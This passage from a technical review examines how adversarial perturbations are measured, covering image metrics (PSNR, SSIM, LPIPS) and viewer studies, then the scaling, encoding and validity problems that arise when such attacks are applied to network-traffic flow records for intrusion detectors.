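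| Smooth (standard deviation 5) | randomly up or down by 20 | 22.1 dB | 0.21 |

SSIM falls only slightly when an image is brightened or when noise is hidden in texture, but it falls sharply when noise is added to a smooth area. This roughly matches what viewers report.

SSIM can still hide a local change because it averages over the picture. In *Hide and Seek*, the obvious black-and-white square in the corner scored 0.953, almost the same as the 0.957 for PGD's faint noise, which was spread across the whole picture.

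Learned perceptual image patch similarity (LPIPS) uses a trained neural network instead of a hand-written formula. It passes both pictures through the network and measures how much the network's internal responses differ, with 0 for identical pictures. It matched viewers' judgements best of the five measures in the table when viewers had no original for comparison, although its correlation of 0.59 is modest. Because LPIPS is a neural network, an attacker could in principle also optimise against it, which would make a low score less reliable evidence that the pictures look alike.

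Neither SSIM nor LPIPS has a fixed value at which changes become visible. With the maximum distortion limited to 8/255, *Hide and Seek* reports average SSIM values from 0.93 to 0.96 and LPIPS values from 0.005 to 0.011. At the same limit, *RAID* (2025), a set of altered images for testing detectors of AI-generated pictures, reports an SSIM of 0.85 and an LPIPS of 0.09. Five of the six collections in *Hide and Seek* consist of small images, which may explain part of the gap, and papers also use different networks for LPIPS. *RAID* states that a low LPIPS only supports a claim of low measured distortion, so it does not call its changes imperceptible.

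### Viewer studies from 2025 and 2026

In *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, Redgrave and Czajka (2025) found that people almost always missed the weakest adversarial changes they tested and detected stronger ones at a "semi-consistent rate". They conclude that robustness to very small changes deserves more attention than it gets, because people will not catch those attacks.

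At 8/255, the results depend heavily on the task. *An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization* (2025) showed volunteers pairs of high-resolution face photographs, one altered and one original, and they identified the altered one 60.8% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, so if people either saw the change or guessed, they saw it in about 22% of the pairs.

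*Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026) instead asked people to label single images as altered or clean. They correctly labelled 42% of the altered images at 16/255 and 27.4% at 8/255. Those percentages are hard to interpret without knowing how often people wrongly flagged clean images. In *Hide and Seek*, viewers without a reference wrongly flagged 23.7% of clean images.

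A second experiment in the same 2026 paper shows that two attacks with the same limit can look very different. Ten people saw 40 images from four attacks, all limited to 16/255, and picked the 20 that looked most altered. They picked 84% of the images from one attack and about 30% of those from each of two others. The participants believed that half the images were clean, but all 40 were altered. Because they had to pick exactly half, the rates for the four attacks must average 50%. The rates therefore only rank the attacks against one another, and a rate of 30% does not mean that the changes in the other 70% of images were invisible.

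*SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025), the largest recent study, looks at attacks with no limit on pixel changes. It uses more than 34,000 ratings from 346 people who passed a colour-blindness test. It defines an attack as imperceptible if people rate its images, on average, within 0.2 points of real ones for signs of modification. None of the six attacks tested met this standard, although all were designed to make changes that look natural. The definition doesn't require the original image, so it suits the common situation in which a viewer sees only the altered one.

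### The 30 dB and 40 dB thresholds

Many papers don't test their images on viewers and instead assume that once the PSNR is above some threshold, people cannot see the change. Two recent papers use thresholds of 30 dB and 40 dB. However, a limit on the maximum absolute distortion already guarantees a minimum PSNR, which is 30.07 dB for a limit of 8/255 and 42.1 dB for 2/255. An attack limited to 8/255 therefore always passes the 30 dB threshold, and one limited to 2/255 always passes the 40 dB threshold, so passing is not evidence that people cannot see the change.

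The results in *Hide and Seek* also contradict the 30 dB threshold. Six of its noise attacks had a budget of 8/255 and averaged between 30.4 and 32.8 dB. When students saw attacked images beside the originals, they noticed noise attacks on finished classifiers 62.0% of the time. They reported a difference in 5.2% of identical pairs. The 62.0% covers nine attacks, including Carlini and Wagner's, which students noticed 23.3% of the time. If the nine count equally, students must have noticed the six attacks with the 8/255 budget at least about 56% of the time on average, even if they noticed the other two every time.

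The 40 dB threshold matches what people see more closely. Images altered by Carlini and Wagner's attack averaged 44.3 dB, yet students detected 23.3% of them, well above the false-alarm rate, though some of these images may have fallen below 40 dB. The threshold would also reject WaNet, at 33.6 dB, even though students missed its changes nearly as often.

In *Enhancing Adversarial Defense via Brain Activity Integration Without Adversarial Examples*, Nakajima, Maeda and colleagues (2025) use the 40 dB PSNR threshold to support an assumption behind their method. They defend CLIP, a model that links images to text, using brain scans of a person looking at photographs. Those photographs were all unaltered, so the researchers have to assume that altered ones would produce much the same brain activity. In support, they report that images altered by four attacks with a budget of 2/255 averaged 43.3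 to 44.6 dB, with SSIM between 0.985 and 0.989. They cite an earlier study for the claim that people cannot see the changes when PSNR is above 40 dB and SSIM is above 0.985.

Every attack was certain to pass the PSNR part of this test, because the budget guarantees at least 42.1 dB. An attack could fail the SSIM part, and it is unclear whether one of them passed, because its printed score is exactly 0.985. Changes this small may well be invisible, as Redgrave and Czajka's finding about the weakest attacks suggests. But that evidence comes from viewers, and a change that nobody notices could still affect the brain's response.

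Kwon and Baek (2026), in *Empirical analysis of adversarial robustness in 3D Gaussian Splatting*, use the 30 dB threshold. Gaussian splatting builds a three-dimensional scene out of many soft, coloured blobs fitted to photographs taken from different angles. Kwon and Baek altered the photographs to spoil the scene. The altered photographs averaged 36.7 dB, and Kwon and Baek take this figure and their own inspection of the images as confirmation that the changes are imperceptible.

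The attack's budget of 16/255 guarantees a PSNR of only 24.0 dB, so the reported 36.7 dB adds some information. It corresponds to a typical change of about 3.7 brightness levels. But the attack concentrates its changes on the main objects and leaves the background largely unchanged, while PSNR averages over both. If the objects filled a quarter of the picture and the background did not change at all, PSNR over the objects alone would be 6 dB lower, or 30.7 dB. If they filled a tenth, it would be 26.7 dB, which is below the paper's threshold.

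The reported maximum is a more serious problem. A budget of 16/255 is 0.063 on the 0–1 scale, and the paper says the attack brings every change back within this limit at each step. Yet the mean maximum distortion in its results is 0.187, or about 48/255, which is three times the limit. The largest values for the two scenes are 0.2196 and 0.2118. These numbers are impossible if the attack enforced the limit as described and the measurements cover only what the attack added.

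Kwon and Baek do not explain the discrepancy. The two largest values correspond to exactly 56 and 54 levels, which suggests that Kwon and Baek measured saved 8-bit image files. Lossy compression or resizing could then have added errors that the attack's limit did not control, though this is a guess. The discrepancy is not visible in the PSNR, because a few changes of 48 levels barely affect it in a photograph of 1600 by 1200 pixels.

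## Units, scaling and the choice of peak for network traffic

An image's file format puts every pixel value on the same brightness scale. A flow record mixes seconds, packets, bytes and yes/no flags, so anyone who measures a change to it must first decide how to weigh these units against each other.

### From image toolkits to flow records

Traffic researchers largely adopted both the attacks and the measures from image research. Clements and colleagues rebuilt Kitsune's neural network in TensorFlow, a machine-learning framework, and attacked it with algorithms from CleverHans, a library of published attacks. Each of these algorithms has a measure built in, so choosing an attack usually means choosing a measure too. For example, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), the one-step attack behind the panda picture, limits the maximum absolute distortion.

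Clements and colleagues warned that these distances have no visual meaning for traffic, but justified keeping them by treating Kitsune's extracted features as a substitute for what an observer would see. Roshan, Zafar and Haque repeat the warning almost word for word in *Untargeted White-box Adversarial Attack with Heuristic Defence Methods* (2023). They add that traffic features may be binary, categorical or continuous, but still run FGSM and three other well-known attacks on traffic records.

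The measures also came to be used on network traffic through data arranged as images. A convolutional network takes a grid as input, so some researchers write the bytes of a file or a traffic flow into one and treat each byte as a grey level. A change of one grey level can then represent very different changes in the traffic, even though 255 seems an obvious peak for PSNR. For example, a port number takes up two bytes, and raising the first byte by 1 raises the port by 256, while raising the second by 1 raises it by only 1.

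Khormali, Abusnaina and colleagues (2019), in *COPYCAT*, tested ordinary image attacks on such data, using malicious program files instead of traffic. They turned the files into greyscale pictures and ran five attacks from CleverHans on two collections. The mildest result had an average L2 distance of 2.44. Their pixel counts imply pictures of about 10,240 pixels, so with values from 0 to 1 this is roughly 32 dB, above the 30 dB threshold that some image papers use. None of the files altered by these attacks would run, though resizing the pictures to a fixed shape may have damaged the files by itself. Every file from their own method, which added data without changing the original bytes, still ran.

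Traffic studies such as these give the size of a change as ε or as an Lp distance, the family that includes L1, L2 and maximum absolute distortion. Both depend on the scale of the features, and PSNR also depends on the peak.

### Raw units

The simplest option is to subtract the records without rescaling them. Take the invented exchange from earlier, with a duration of 4 seconds, 20 packets, a mean length of 150 bytes and 3,000 bytes in total. Suppose an attack doubles the duration to 8 seconds and lengthens the packets by 1%, so that the mean becomes 151.5 and the total 3,030. The L1 distance is 4 + 1.5 + 30 = 35.5. The change in total bytes makes up 85% of that distance and 98% of the sum of squared changes, and it sets the maximum at 30. All three measures therefore mostly reflect a 1% change in bytes, while the doubled duration has little or no effect on them.

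Some tools record durations in microseconds. The same change to the same exchange then has an L1 distance of 4,000,031.5 and a maximum absolute distortion of 4,000,000, and the bytes have almost no effect on either. In raw units, the feature with the largest numbers dominates every measure, and which feature that is can depend on whether the tool records seconds or microseconds.

### Min-max scaling

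Min-max scaling removes the dependence on units. It subtracts a feature's smallest value in a dataset and divides by the width of its range, so that every feature runs from 0 to 1. Kitsune scales its inputs this way.

The result looks like an image, and ε looks like an image budget. But as *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) spells out for images, a distortion of 0.031 on the 0–1 scale corresponds to 8/256, and that is the same step in brightness at every pixel. In a flow record, a single ε stands for a different physical change in each column:

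| Feature | Range in the dataset | Value in the record | A change of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | 0 to 120 seconds | 4 seconds | 1.2 seconds |
| Packets | 0 to 200,000 | 20 | 2,000 packets |
| Mean packet length | 0 to 1,500 bytes | 150 bytes | 15 bytes |
| Yes/no flag | 0 or 1 | 0 | impossible |

Adding 15 bytes to the mean length is a modest change, but adding 2,000 packets to an exchange of 20 makes it about a hundred times as long. Subtracting 2,000 leaves −1,980 packets, which is impossible. *Adversarial Examples in Constrained Domains* (2020) gives negative port numbers as a similar example of an invalid record.

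An attack can avoid negative counts by keeping every altered feature between 0 and 1, as the definition in *NetDiffuser* (2026) requires. The scaled packet count in this record can then fall by at most 0.0001 but still rise by the full 0.01.

Network traffic tends to consist of many small exchanges and a few enormous ones, so scaling by the largest count puts most records close to zero. If a count of 200,000 packets is scaled to 1, going from 20 packets to 40 is a change of 0.0001. If that were the only change in a record of 100 features, the PSNR would be 100 dB, which in an image would mean practically no change.

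Very small budgets cause the opposite problem. A count can only change by whole packets, and one packet is 0.000005 on this scale. An attack with an ε of 0.000001 would move the count by a fifth of a packet, so rounding would remove the change.

### What one outlier does

The range comes from the data, so one unusual record can change it. Suppose the longest exchange lasts 120 seconds and an attack lengthens another by 1.2 seconds, leaving the other 99 features unchanged. The maximum distortion is 0.01 and PSNR is 60 dB. Adding a single 1,200-second exchange to the dataset reduces the scaled change to 0.001 and raises PSNR to 80 dB, even though the attack still adds 1.2 seconds to the same exchange.

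The gain is this large only because no other feature changed. If all 100 features had changed by 0.01 and the outlier had stretched the range of only one of them, PSNR would have risen by 0.04 dB.

If a study fixes ε at 0.01 in advance, the same outlier raises the permitted change in duration from 1.2 seconds to 12. The maximum distortion reported in the paper would stay at 0.01, even though the attack could change the duration by ten times as much.

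Some analysts cut off the extremes, for example by treating every value above the 99th percentile as 1. This stabilises the range, but a feature already above the cutoff can rise further without adding to the measured distortion.

Deployment raises the same issue. Kitsune takes its minimum and maximum from the traffic it sees during training, and its designers meant each copy to learn the traffic of its own part of the network. A change of 2,000 packets may therefore be 0.01 at a busy switch and 0.5 at a quiet one. (At the quiet switch, a busy exchange could also land above 1, outside the range that was supposed to contain everything.)

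### Standard deviations, and the claim that 1% goes unnoticed

Standardising subtracts a feature's mean and divides by its standard deviation, so a change of 1 means one standard deviation. Raj, Bastian and colleagues (2026) standardise their features in *Categorical Robustness Assessment for Machine Learning based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*. They describe ε = 0.01 as "Just 1% of the normalized feature range" and say such changes might not even be noticeable in raw features.

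When data is standardised, ε = 0.01 permits a change of 0.01 standard deviations. A standard deviation can never exceed half the range, so this change is at most 0.5% of the range, and usually far less for uneven traffic counts. If packet counts range from 0 to 200,000 with a standard deviation of 1,000, ε = 0.01 permits a change of 10 packets, or 0.005% of the range.

Whether anyone would notice a change depends on the feature. If mean packet length has a standard deviation of 300 bytes, the attack may change it by 3 bytes, which seems unlikely to be noticed. Ten extra packets would go unnoticed in an exchange of 50,000 but would make the 20-packet exchange 50% longer.

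The question hardly makes sense for other features in the study. Raj and colleagues convert the transport protocol and each flow's identifier to integers. A small change to TCP's integer gives a value between those for TCP and another protocol. With a million identifiers used once each, an ε of a hundredth of a standard deviation moves a record nearly 2,900 places along the list, to a different flow. They convert timestamps to seconds since 1970. If the traffic were spread evenly over five days, the same ε would move a record by about 21 minutes.

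This may matter for the study's main result. At ε = 0.01, FGSM examples built against a neural network cut the accuracy of a random forest (a classifier that combines many decision trees) from 99.98% to 26.8%, while the neural network still scored 95.5%. Raj and colleagues plausibly attribute the drop to the sharp thresholds in decision trees. But researchers often record such datasets by running one kind of attack at a time, which lets a classifier learn when each attack took place. If the forest relied on the timestamp, moving a record by 20 minutes could be enough to mislead it, regardless of its thresholds on other features. Readers can't tell from ε alone whether this happened.

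They argue that changes of up to 0.1 correspond to plausible adjustments of packet timing, sizes or counts, but concede in the limitations that these attacks still produce broken packets.

Standardisation also inflates changes to rare flags. A flag that is set in one record out of 10,000 has a standard deviation of about 0.01. Switching it on is a change of 1 after min-max scaling but 100 after standardisation, so one such flag would determine the maximum absolute distortion and dominate the L1 distance and PSNR.

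### Logarithms

For counts and durations that vary over several orders of magnitude, an analyst can take the logarithm of 1 + x first and apply min-max scaling afterwards. Equal steps on the new scale then correspond to roughly equal percentages instead of equal numbers of packets. This is what a change of 0.01 means for the packet count under each option, with the same maximum of 200,000 and standard deviation of 1,000 as before:

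| Scaling | Exchange of 20 packets | Exchange of 100,000 packets |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.01 packets | 0.01 packets |
| Min-max | 2,000 packets | 2,000 packets |
| Standardised | 10 packets | 10 packets |
| Logarithm, then min-max | about 3 packets | about 13,000 packets |

A logarithmic scale suits a feature if a 13% increase matters about equally in small and large exchanges. It is a poor choice if the number of added packets is what matters, because adding 13,000 packets to a large exchange can change the logarithm about as much as adding 3 to a small one.

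Log transforms make the scale much less sensitive to outliers. If one record raises the largest packet count tenfold, to 2 million, the PSNR of an unchanged attack on that feature rises by 1.5 dB, compared with 20 dB under plain min-max scaling.

### One peak or one for each feature

Computing PSNR on raw data with a single peak for the whole record has the same defect as raw L1. For example, a record might have 100 features, one of which is a duration of up to 120 seconds recorded in microseconds, so the peak is 120,000,000. If an attack changes only the packet count, moving it across its full range of 200,000 packets, the PSNR is 75.6 dB. After min-max scaling, the same attack is change D from the earlier table, with a PSNR of 20 dB.

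The alternative is to divide each change by the width of its own feature's range, Rᵢ, before squaring:

PSNR = −10 log10 [ ((δ₁/R₁)² + (δ₂/R₂)² + … + (δₙ/Rₙ)²) / n ].

If Rᵢ comes from the smallest and largest values in the dataset, this is exactly min-max scaling with a peak of 1. The two look like separate decisions in a methods section, but choosing one settles the other. (Computing a separate PSNR for each feature and averaging the decibels is a different calculation, and it breaks down as soon as one feature stays the same, because that feature's PSNR is infinite.)

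Standardised features have no natural peak. If every feature changes by 0.01, a peak of 1 gives a PSNR of 40 dB. The packet count in the example spans 200 standard deviations, and using 200 as the peak gives 86 dB. A PSNR on standardised data means very little unless the paper states the peak.

Occasionally, the traffic format defines a value's range, as image formats do for pixels. *SDN-Based False Data Detection With Its Mitigation and Machine Learning Robustness* lists how to decode 20 signals from a car's internal network. Each signal has a fixed number of bits, and its real value is an offset plus a scale factor times the stored integer. Engine temperature has 8 bits, a factor of 0.75 and an offset of −48, so it ranges from −48 to 143.25. The peak should be the width of this range, 191.25. Using the largest value, 143.25, instead would lower PSNR by 2.5 dB.

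When a signal's range is taken from the format, outliers can't stretch the scale. But the format may allow values that never occur. The signal labelled N, presumably engine speed, has 16 bits and a factor of 0.25, which allows values up to about 16,400 revolutions per minute. If the engine never exceeds 6,500, using the format's range instead of the observed range raises the PSNR of any change to this signal by 8 dB. The brake signal has the opposite problem. Its two bits allow only four values, so the smallest possible change is a third of the range.

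Many features of flow records, such as total bytes, have no useful upper limit in the format, so their peak can only come from a dataset or from somebody's judgement of what is normal.

### Categories

Splitting a category into separate columns of zeros and ones is called one-hot encoding. Changing the category alters two columns by 1, so the maximum absolute distortion is 1 and the L1 distance is 2, however alike the two categories are. Relabelling ordinary web traffic as encrypted web traffic gives the same values as relabelling it as email. In a record with 122 columns, the PSNR is 10 log10(122 / 2) = 17.9 dB. By this measure, it is a larger change than moving every column by 0.1, which gives 20 dB.

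Numbering the categories in a single column instead makes the measured size of a change depend on their arbitrary order. With TCP, UDP and ICMP as 0, 1 and 2, a switch from TCP to ICMP is twice as large as one from TCP to UDP. If the categories are numbered alphabetically, the two switches are equal.

An attack that limits maximum distortion to ε = 0.01 can turn a one-hot TCP record into one that is 0.99 TCP and 0.01 UDP. No such packet exists, and rounding to the nearest category restores the original, as it does for any ε below 0.5. A limit on maximum distortion therefore either rules out category changes or is so loose that it hardly restricts the numerical features. It makes more sense to count changed categories separately and compute the three measures on the numerical features alone.

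### Success rates at ε = 0.01

Mohammadian, Lashkari and Ghorbani (2022), in *Evaluating Deep Learning-based NIDS in Adversarial Settings*, show how much these choices matter when reading a result. They trained a neural network on 76 features from each of two public traffic collections, CIC-IDS2017 and CIC-DDoS2019, and attacked every record that it classified correctly with FGSM. They left out addresses, ports, protocol, timestamps and flow identifiers, which avoids the oddest changes described above. The success rates, with all 76 features open to attack, were:

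| Records | ε = 0.001 | ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| CIC-IDS2017, all | 9.05% | 38.22% |
| – benign | 2.73% | 26.14% |
| – distributed denial of service | 36.44% | 99.15% |
| – botnet | 96.7% | 100% |
| – SSH password guessing | 0.13% | 100% |
| CIC-DDoS2019, all | 1.14% | 39.76% |

The overall success rate of 38.22% includes every wrong label, so benign records that the network classified as attacks also count as successes. Benign records make up about four fifths of that dataset. Without them, the rate at ε = 0.01 is 88%, which still includes records whose label only changed from one attack category to another.

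Small differences in ε also have large effects. Raising it from 0.01 to 0.015 lifts the overall rate on CIC-IDS2017 from 38% to 53%, and password guessing goes from almost completely resistant to not resistant at all between the two columns of the table. A scaling choice that changes the effective size of ε by a factor of two or ten could therefore change the conclusion.

Mohammadian and colleagues don't state how they scaled the features. If they used min-max scaling, an ε of 0.01 is 1% of each feature's range. If they standardised, it is a hundredth of a standard deviation, which could be a few packets instead of thousands. PSNR and L1 distance can't be used to tell which scaling they used, because FGSM moves every feature it can by exactly ε. Under either scaling, 76 features would give an L1 distance of 0.76 and, with a peak of 1, a PSNR of 40 dB.

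When Mohammadian and colleagues compared feature groups at ε = 0.01, attacks restricted to packet-header features, most of them flags, succeeded on only 0.46% of the CIC-IDS2017 records, against 17.35% for attacks restricted to features of packets sent in the forward direction. The header group is smaller, and they suggest that flags may have little effect on detection. But changing a flag by a hundredth is not comparable in effort to changing a packet count by a hundredth of its range, so the ranking partly reflects the units.

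They also conclude that CIC-DDoS2019 is the more robust collection, mainly because fewer attacks succeed there at ε = 0.001. If each collection was scaled by its own values, the same ε allows changes of different sizes in seconds and packets in each. The difference in attack success could then come from the feature ranges as well as from the classifier. To tell which, a reader would need the minimum and maximum of each feature, or its mean and standard deviation.

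## Checking that the changed record is possible and still describes the attack

An altered flow record may be impossible even if the distortion is tiny. A record is valid if some real sequence of packets could produce it. Real records come from traffic space, the set of packet sequences, through an extractor, software that reads the packets and computes the features. An attack that edits records directly works in feature space, the set of all rows of numbers that the classifier would accept as input. Many of those rows couldn't come from any packet sequence.

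Photographs hardly have this problem, because any grid of whole numbers from 0 to 255 is a picture a screen can show. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Cortellazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) contrasts images with domains such as software, where there is no clear way to turn feature values back into a real object. The same is true of flow records.

### From legal values to a working attack

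Four checks, from the cheapest to the most demanding, can show whether an altered record is still what it claims to be:

| Check | A record that fails | What the check needs |
|---|---|---|
| Every value has a legal range and type | A duration of −22 seconds | The record |
| Features computed from the same packets agree | 10 packets and 5,000 bytes, but a mean length of 515 | The record and the extractor's definitions |
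| Protocol rules hold | A remote login over SSH, with UDP as the transport protocol | The record for some rules, packets for others |
| The traffic still does what the attack needs | A flood too slow to overload its target | Packets and a test target |

A range check can catch obvious errors. *A Landscape of Adversarial Threats to Machine Learning-Based Intrusion Detection* (Merzouk, 2024) reports that DeepFool set a count of received bytes to −200 MB. A version of Carlini and Wagner's attack set a packet's time to live to 474. This field limits how many routers may pass the packet on, and it has 8 bits, so it can't exceed 255. A type check also catches a count of half a packet, or a yes/no flag with a value of 0.1. Where possible, the range limits should come from the feature's definition, since a duration longer than any in the dataset is unusual but possible.

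To test whether features agree, an analyst has to know how the extractor defines them. If the total includes packet headers and the mean length doesn't, the two will disagree even in genuine traffic. It makes sense to run the checks on unaltered records first, in the original units, and correct any rule those records break.

You can check some protocol rules from the record alone. SSH runs over TCP, so a record that pairs it with UDP is wrong. Other rules depend on the order of the packets. For example, a TCP connection must complete its handshake before any data flows, but a record that only counts the opening packets doesn't show whether that happened.

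The direct way to test whether the attack still works is to send the altered traffic to a test machine and see whether it has the intended effect, much as Khormali and colleagues tried to run their altered program files. This can't be determined from the record.

A record that breaks a correct rule is impossible, but one that passes every check may still break a rule that nobody wrote down. To show that a record is possible, someone has to produce packets that yield that record when run through the same extractor.

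### A possible change can score worse than an impossible one

Take a record with 76 features, the number that Mohammadian and colleagues used. The flow has 10 packets and 5,000 bytes, so its mean packet length is 500 bytes. Suppose that min-max scaling used ranges of 0 to 200 for packets, 0 to 100,000 for total bytes and 0 to 1,500 for mean length. Here are three ways to change the record:

| Change | Possible? | PSNR | L1 distance | Maximum absolute distortion |
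|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raise the mean length to 515, nothing else | No | 58.8 dB | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Add two 500-byte packets | Yes | at most 55.8 dB | at least 0.02 | at least 0.01 |
| Add two 40-byte packets | Yes | at most 44.5 dB | at least 0.062 | at least 0.051 |

Raising the mean by 15 bytes changes one column by 15 / 1,500 = 0.01, so the PSNR is 10 log10(76 / 0.0001) = 58.8 dB. As in the earlier 165-byte example, the new mean does not match the total.

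A machine can easily send two more 500-byte packets. The count rises from 10 to 12 and the total from 5,000 to 6,000, which moves two columns by 0.01 each, while the mean stays at 500. The table's values for this change are limits because other columns, such as the duration or the byte rate, will probably move too. Many feature sets also have more than one column for the same quantity, and a real change to the traffic moves all of them. The impossible change therefore has the better PSNR and L1 distance, and the possible change can at best equal its maximum absolute distortion.

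Two 40-byte packets add only 80 bytes of traffic, compared with 1,000 for the larger packets, but they cause much more distortion. They lower the mean length from 500 to about 423 bytes, a change of 0.051. A budget of ε = 0.01 would rule out this change but allow the impossible one.

Verkerken, D'hooge and Volckaert (2026) describe a similar mismatch in practice, examining how a tiny change on the attacker's own machine can have very large effects in feature space. A study that considers only small changes to the record would exclude such an attack, however easy it is to carry out.

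### The smallest maximum and the most invalid records

Merzouk ran seven attacks on malicious records from three public traffic collections and counted how many altered records broke each of three rules. A record failed if a value fell outside the range in the test data, if a column that should hold 0 or 1 held something else, or if the record belonged to several categories at once, such as TCP and UDP. These are the results for six of the attacks on UNSW-NB15, a collection of simulated traffic from 2015:

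| Attack | Mean number of columns changed | Mean maximum distortion | Value out of range | Non-binary value | Several categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 196 | 0.1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| DeepFool | 196 | 0.01 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Carlini and Wagner, L-infinity | 22.9 | 0.07 | 93.2% | 93.4% | 48.8% |
| Carlini and Wagner, L2 | 16.0 | 0.2 | 99.6% | 99.97% | 0% |
| Carlini and Wagner, L0 | 1.2 | 0.48 | 32.8% | 15.2% | 0.02% |
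| JSMA | 2.2 | 0.29 | 6.5% | 68.3% | 68.3% |

(JSMA, the Jacobian-based saliency map attack, changes one influential feature at a time until the label flips. The seventh attack, an iterated version of FGSM called BIM, gave almost the same results as FGSM.)

DeepFool had by far the smallest maximum distortion, but every record it produced was invalid. PSNR would be misleading in the same way. It is at least 40 dB if no column moves by more than 0.01, but about 31 dB if two columns move by 0.29 each, which is a typical change for JSMA. However, JSMA kept far more of its records within range than DeepFool did.

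The number of changed columns is a better guide here. This lends some support to Clements and colleagues' suggestion that it might suit traffic better than the other measures. But changing few columns doesn't guarantee a valid record. JSMA changed about two columns per record, and at least 68% of its records were invalid.

The encoding made some of these failures inevitable. One-hot encoding expands UNSW-NB15's 42 features to 196 columns, 157 of which come from just three features (protocol, service and connection state). Each of those 157 columns must be 0 or 1, so FGSM's step of 0.1 always makes its value invalid. Merzouk also ran the attacks without the usual clipping, which keeps values inside their range. Clipping would have removed many of the range errors, and rounding the category columns would have restored the original categories. The 100% figures are therefore good evidence that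 these attacks produce invalid records, but weaker evidence that the records couldn't be repaired.

How well an attack evades detection has little to do with whether its records are valid. FGSM, BIM and JSMA all reduced the share of malicious records the classifier detected from 88.01% to exactly 11.99%, and Merzouk knew of no clear explanation. The two rates add up to 100%, and the corresponding rates on the other two collections do too, almost exactly. The most likely explanation is that the attacks reversed every decision, so the classifier missed all the malicious records it had previously detected and detected the ones it had missed. If so, FGSM fooled the classifier on every record it had previously detected, even though none of the altered records was valid.

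Merzouk's fourth criterion covers relations between features, such as the one between SSH and TCP. The study did not count violations of this criterion because someone would first have to define the relations for each group of features. The 515-byte record violates none of the three criteria for which the study did count violations.

### Different rules, different shares of invalid records

Grini, Taheri and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Network Adversarial Attacks*, found that up to 80.3% of adversarial examples were invalid. They attacked a neural network trained on the NSL-KDD dataset, which Merzouk also used and which is based on traffic from 1998. Their filter rounds yes/no values to 0 or 1, requires exactly one protocol per record, and checks that the service and the connection flag are possible under that protocol.

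They list duration, byte counts and packet counts among the features that depend on one another. But their published procedure for TCP records doesn't check whether these values agree arithmetically. It would accept a record with 10 packets, 5,000 bytes and a mean packet size of 515 bytes, even though the mean should be 500. The true share of invalid records could therefore be higher than 80.3%.

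The share could also be too high because of how decimals are converted to whole numbers. The text describes rounding to the nearest whole number, but the printed procedure casts values to integers, which in many programming languages cuts off the decimals. If an attack had moved a TCP column from 1 to 0.9, cutting off the decimals would turn it into 0, and the filter would discard a record that rounding would have kept.

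Small differences in the validity rules may explain why the two studies disagree about Carlini and Wagner's attack. The attack had the lowest share of invalid records in Grini and colleagues' comparison, but in Merzouk's results on the same dataset, its L2 version produced a non-binary value in every record. Rounding would repair many of those values, so the same kind of output can look largely valid or entirely invalid depending on the rules.

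Grini and colleagues also report that applying the constraints reduced the severity of most attacks by 52% to 99.8%, so much of the original success depended on impossible records. The filter only discards invalid records and doesn't search for valid ones nearby, so these results don't measure how well the classifier would withstand an attacker who knows the rules. Four attacks yielded no valid examples against a convolutional network, which Grini and colleagues interpret as a sign that the network is more robust. Attacks that ignore the constraints can't establish that.

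### Success rates, correlations and contradictions

In *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026), Espindola, Santin and colleagues tested relations between the numbers in a record. They used 4,937 denial-of-service records from UNSW-NB15, with 24 timing features and 25 volume features (mostly packet lengths and byte totals). They attacked a neural network that had detected 4,788 of these records. They ran FGSM and PGD with 14 budgets from 0.00001 to 0.1 on min-max-scaled data, then converted the altered records back to their original units.

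They checked eight relations:

- Three pairs of columns hold the same byte total (for the whole flow, the forward direction and the backward direction), so the two columns in each pair must match.
- The variance of the packet lengths must equal the square of their standard deviation.
- The mean packet length must lie between the shortest and the longest, again for the whole flow and for each direction.
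- If no packets travelled backward, all features of the backward direction must be zero.

All 4,937 unaltered records passed the checks that applied to them. Espindola and colleagues also measured how much the attacks changed the correlations between features, meaning how closely two features rise and fall together across the whole set of records. These are the results at the largest budget, 0.1. The last column, which follows from their counts, gives the share of the 4,788 records that fooled the classifier without breaking any of the eight relations:

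| Features attacked | Attack | Success rate | Mean change in correlation | Success with no detected contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | FGSM | 61.5% | 0.200 | 60.2% |
| Timing | PGD | 60.0% | 0.214 | 26.2% |
| Volume | FGSM | 72.4% | 0.068 | 0.9% |
| Volume | PGD | 81.4% | 0.063 | 0.02% |
| Both | FGSM | 60.8% | 0.286 | 0.9% |
| Both | PGD | 80.9% | 0.267 | 0.1% |

When PGD attacked the volume features, it fooled the classifier with 3,895 records, and only one of them was free of detected contradictions.

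Attacks on volume features fail because they break the relationships between columns. Suppose the standard deviation ranges from 0 to 700 bytes and the variance from 0 to 490,000, and a record has a standard deviation of 100 and a variance of 10,000. An attack that raises both columns by 0.01 of their range produces 107 and 14,900. A standard deviation of 107 requires a variance of 11,449, so the changed record is impossible even though each change is within the budget.

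A smaller budget doesn't stop an attack from making the record inconsistent. Espindola and colleagues allow two byte totals of about 5,000 to differ by roughly 0.05 bytes. But if the totals range up to 100,000, even their smallest budget lets an attack change one total by a whole byte without changing the other.

The low contradiction rate for FGSM on timing features should be interpreted cautiously, because only one of the eight relations, the one about absent backward traffic, involves timing. None of them tests, for example, whether the mean gap between packets is shorter than the longest gap. The 60.2% is therefore an upper limit on the share of valid successes, and the real share could be far lower. For volume features, none of the relations compares the total with the packet count times the mean. The 515-byte record would pass all eight unless its longest packet was shorter than 515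 bytes.

Larger budgets generally moved the correlations further from their original values, but did not consistently make the attack more successful. For FGSM on both groups of features, raising the budget beyond 0.05 distorted the correlations more and fooled the classifier less often.

Merzouk suggests using the correlation matrix to find which features depend on one another. That seems a reasonable way to find candidate rules, but Espindola and colleagues' results show that a small change in correlations is not evidence that the records are valid. PGD on volume features changed the correlations least of all the attacks in the table, yet it produced contradictions in nearly every successful record. Correlations describe a whole set of records, so they can stay almost the same even when every record contains an arithmetic error.

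For comparison, Espindola and colleagues also changed the timing and length of actual packets and ran the extractor again. Every resulting record passed the checks, as expected, because the extractor computes both byte totals from the same packets. The mean change in correlation was at most 0.034 at the strongest setting. The comparison doesn't show that such changes would fool the classifier or that the altered traffic would still disrupt its target, and Espindola and colleagues don't present it as a test of equally strong attacks.

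### When "benign" is the right answer

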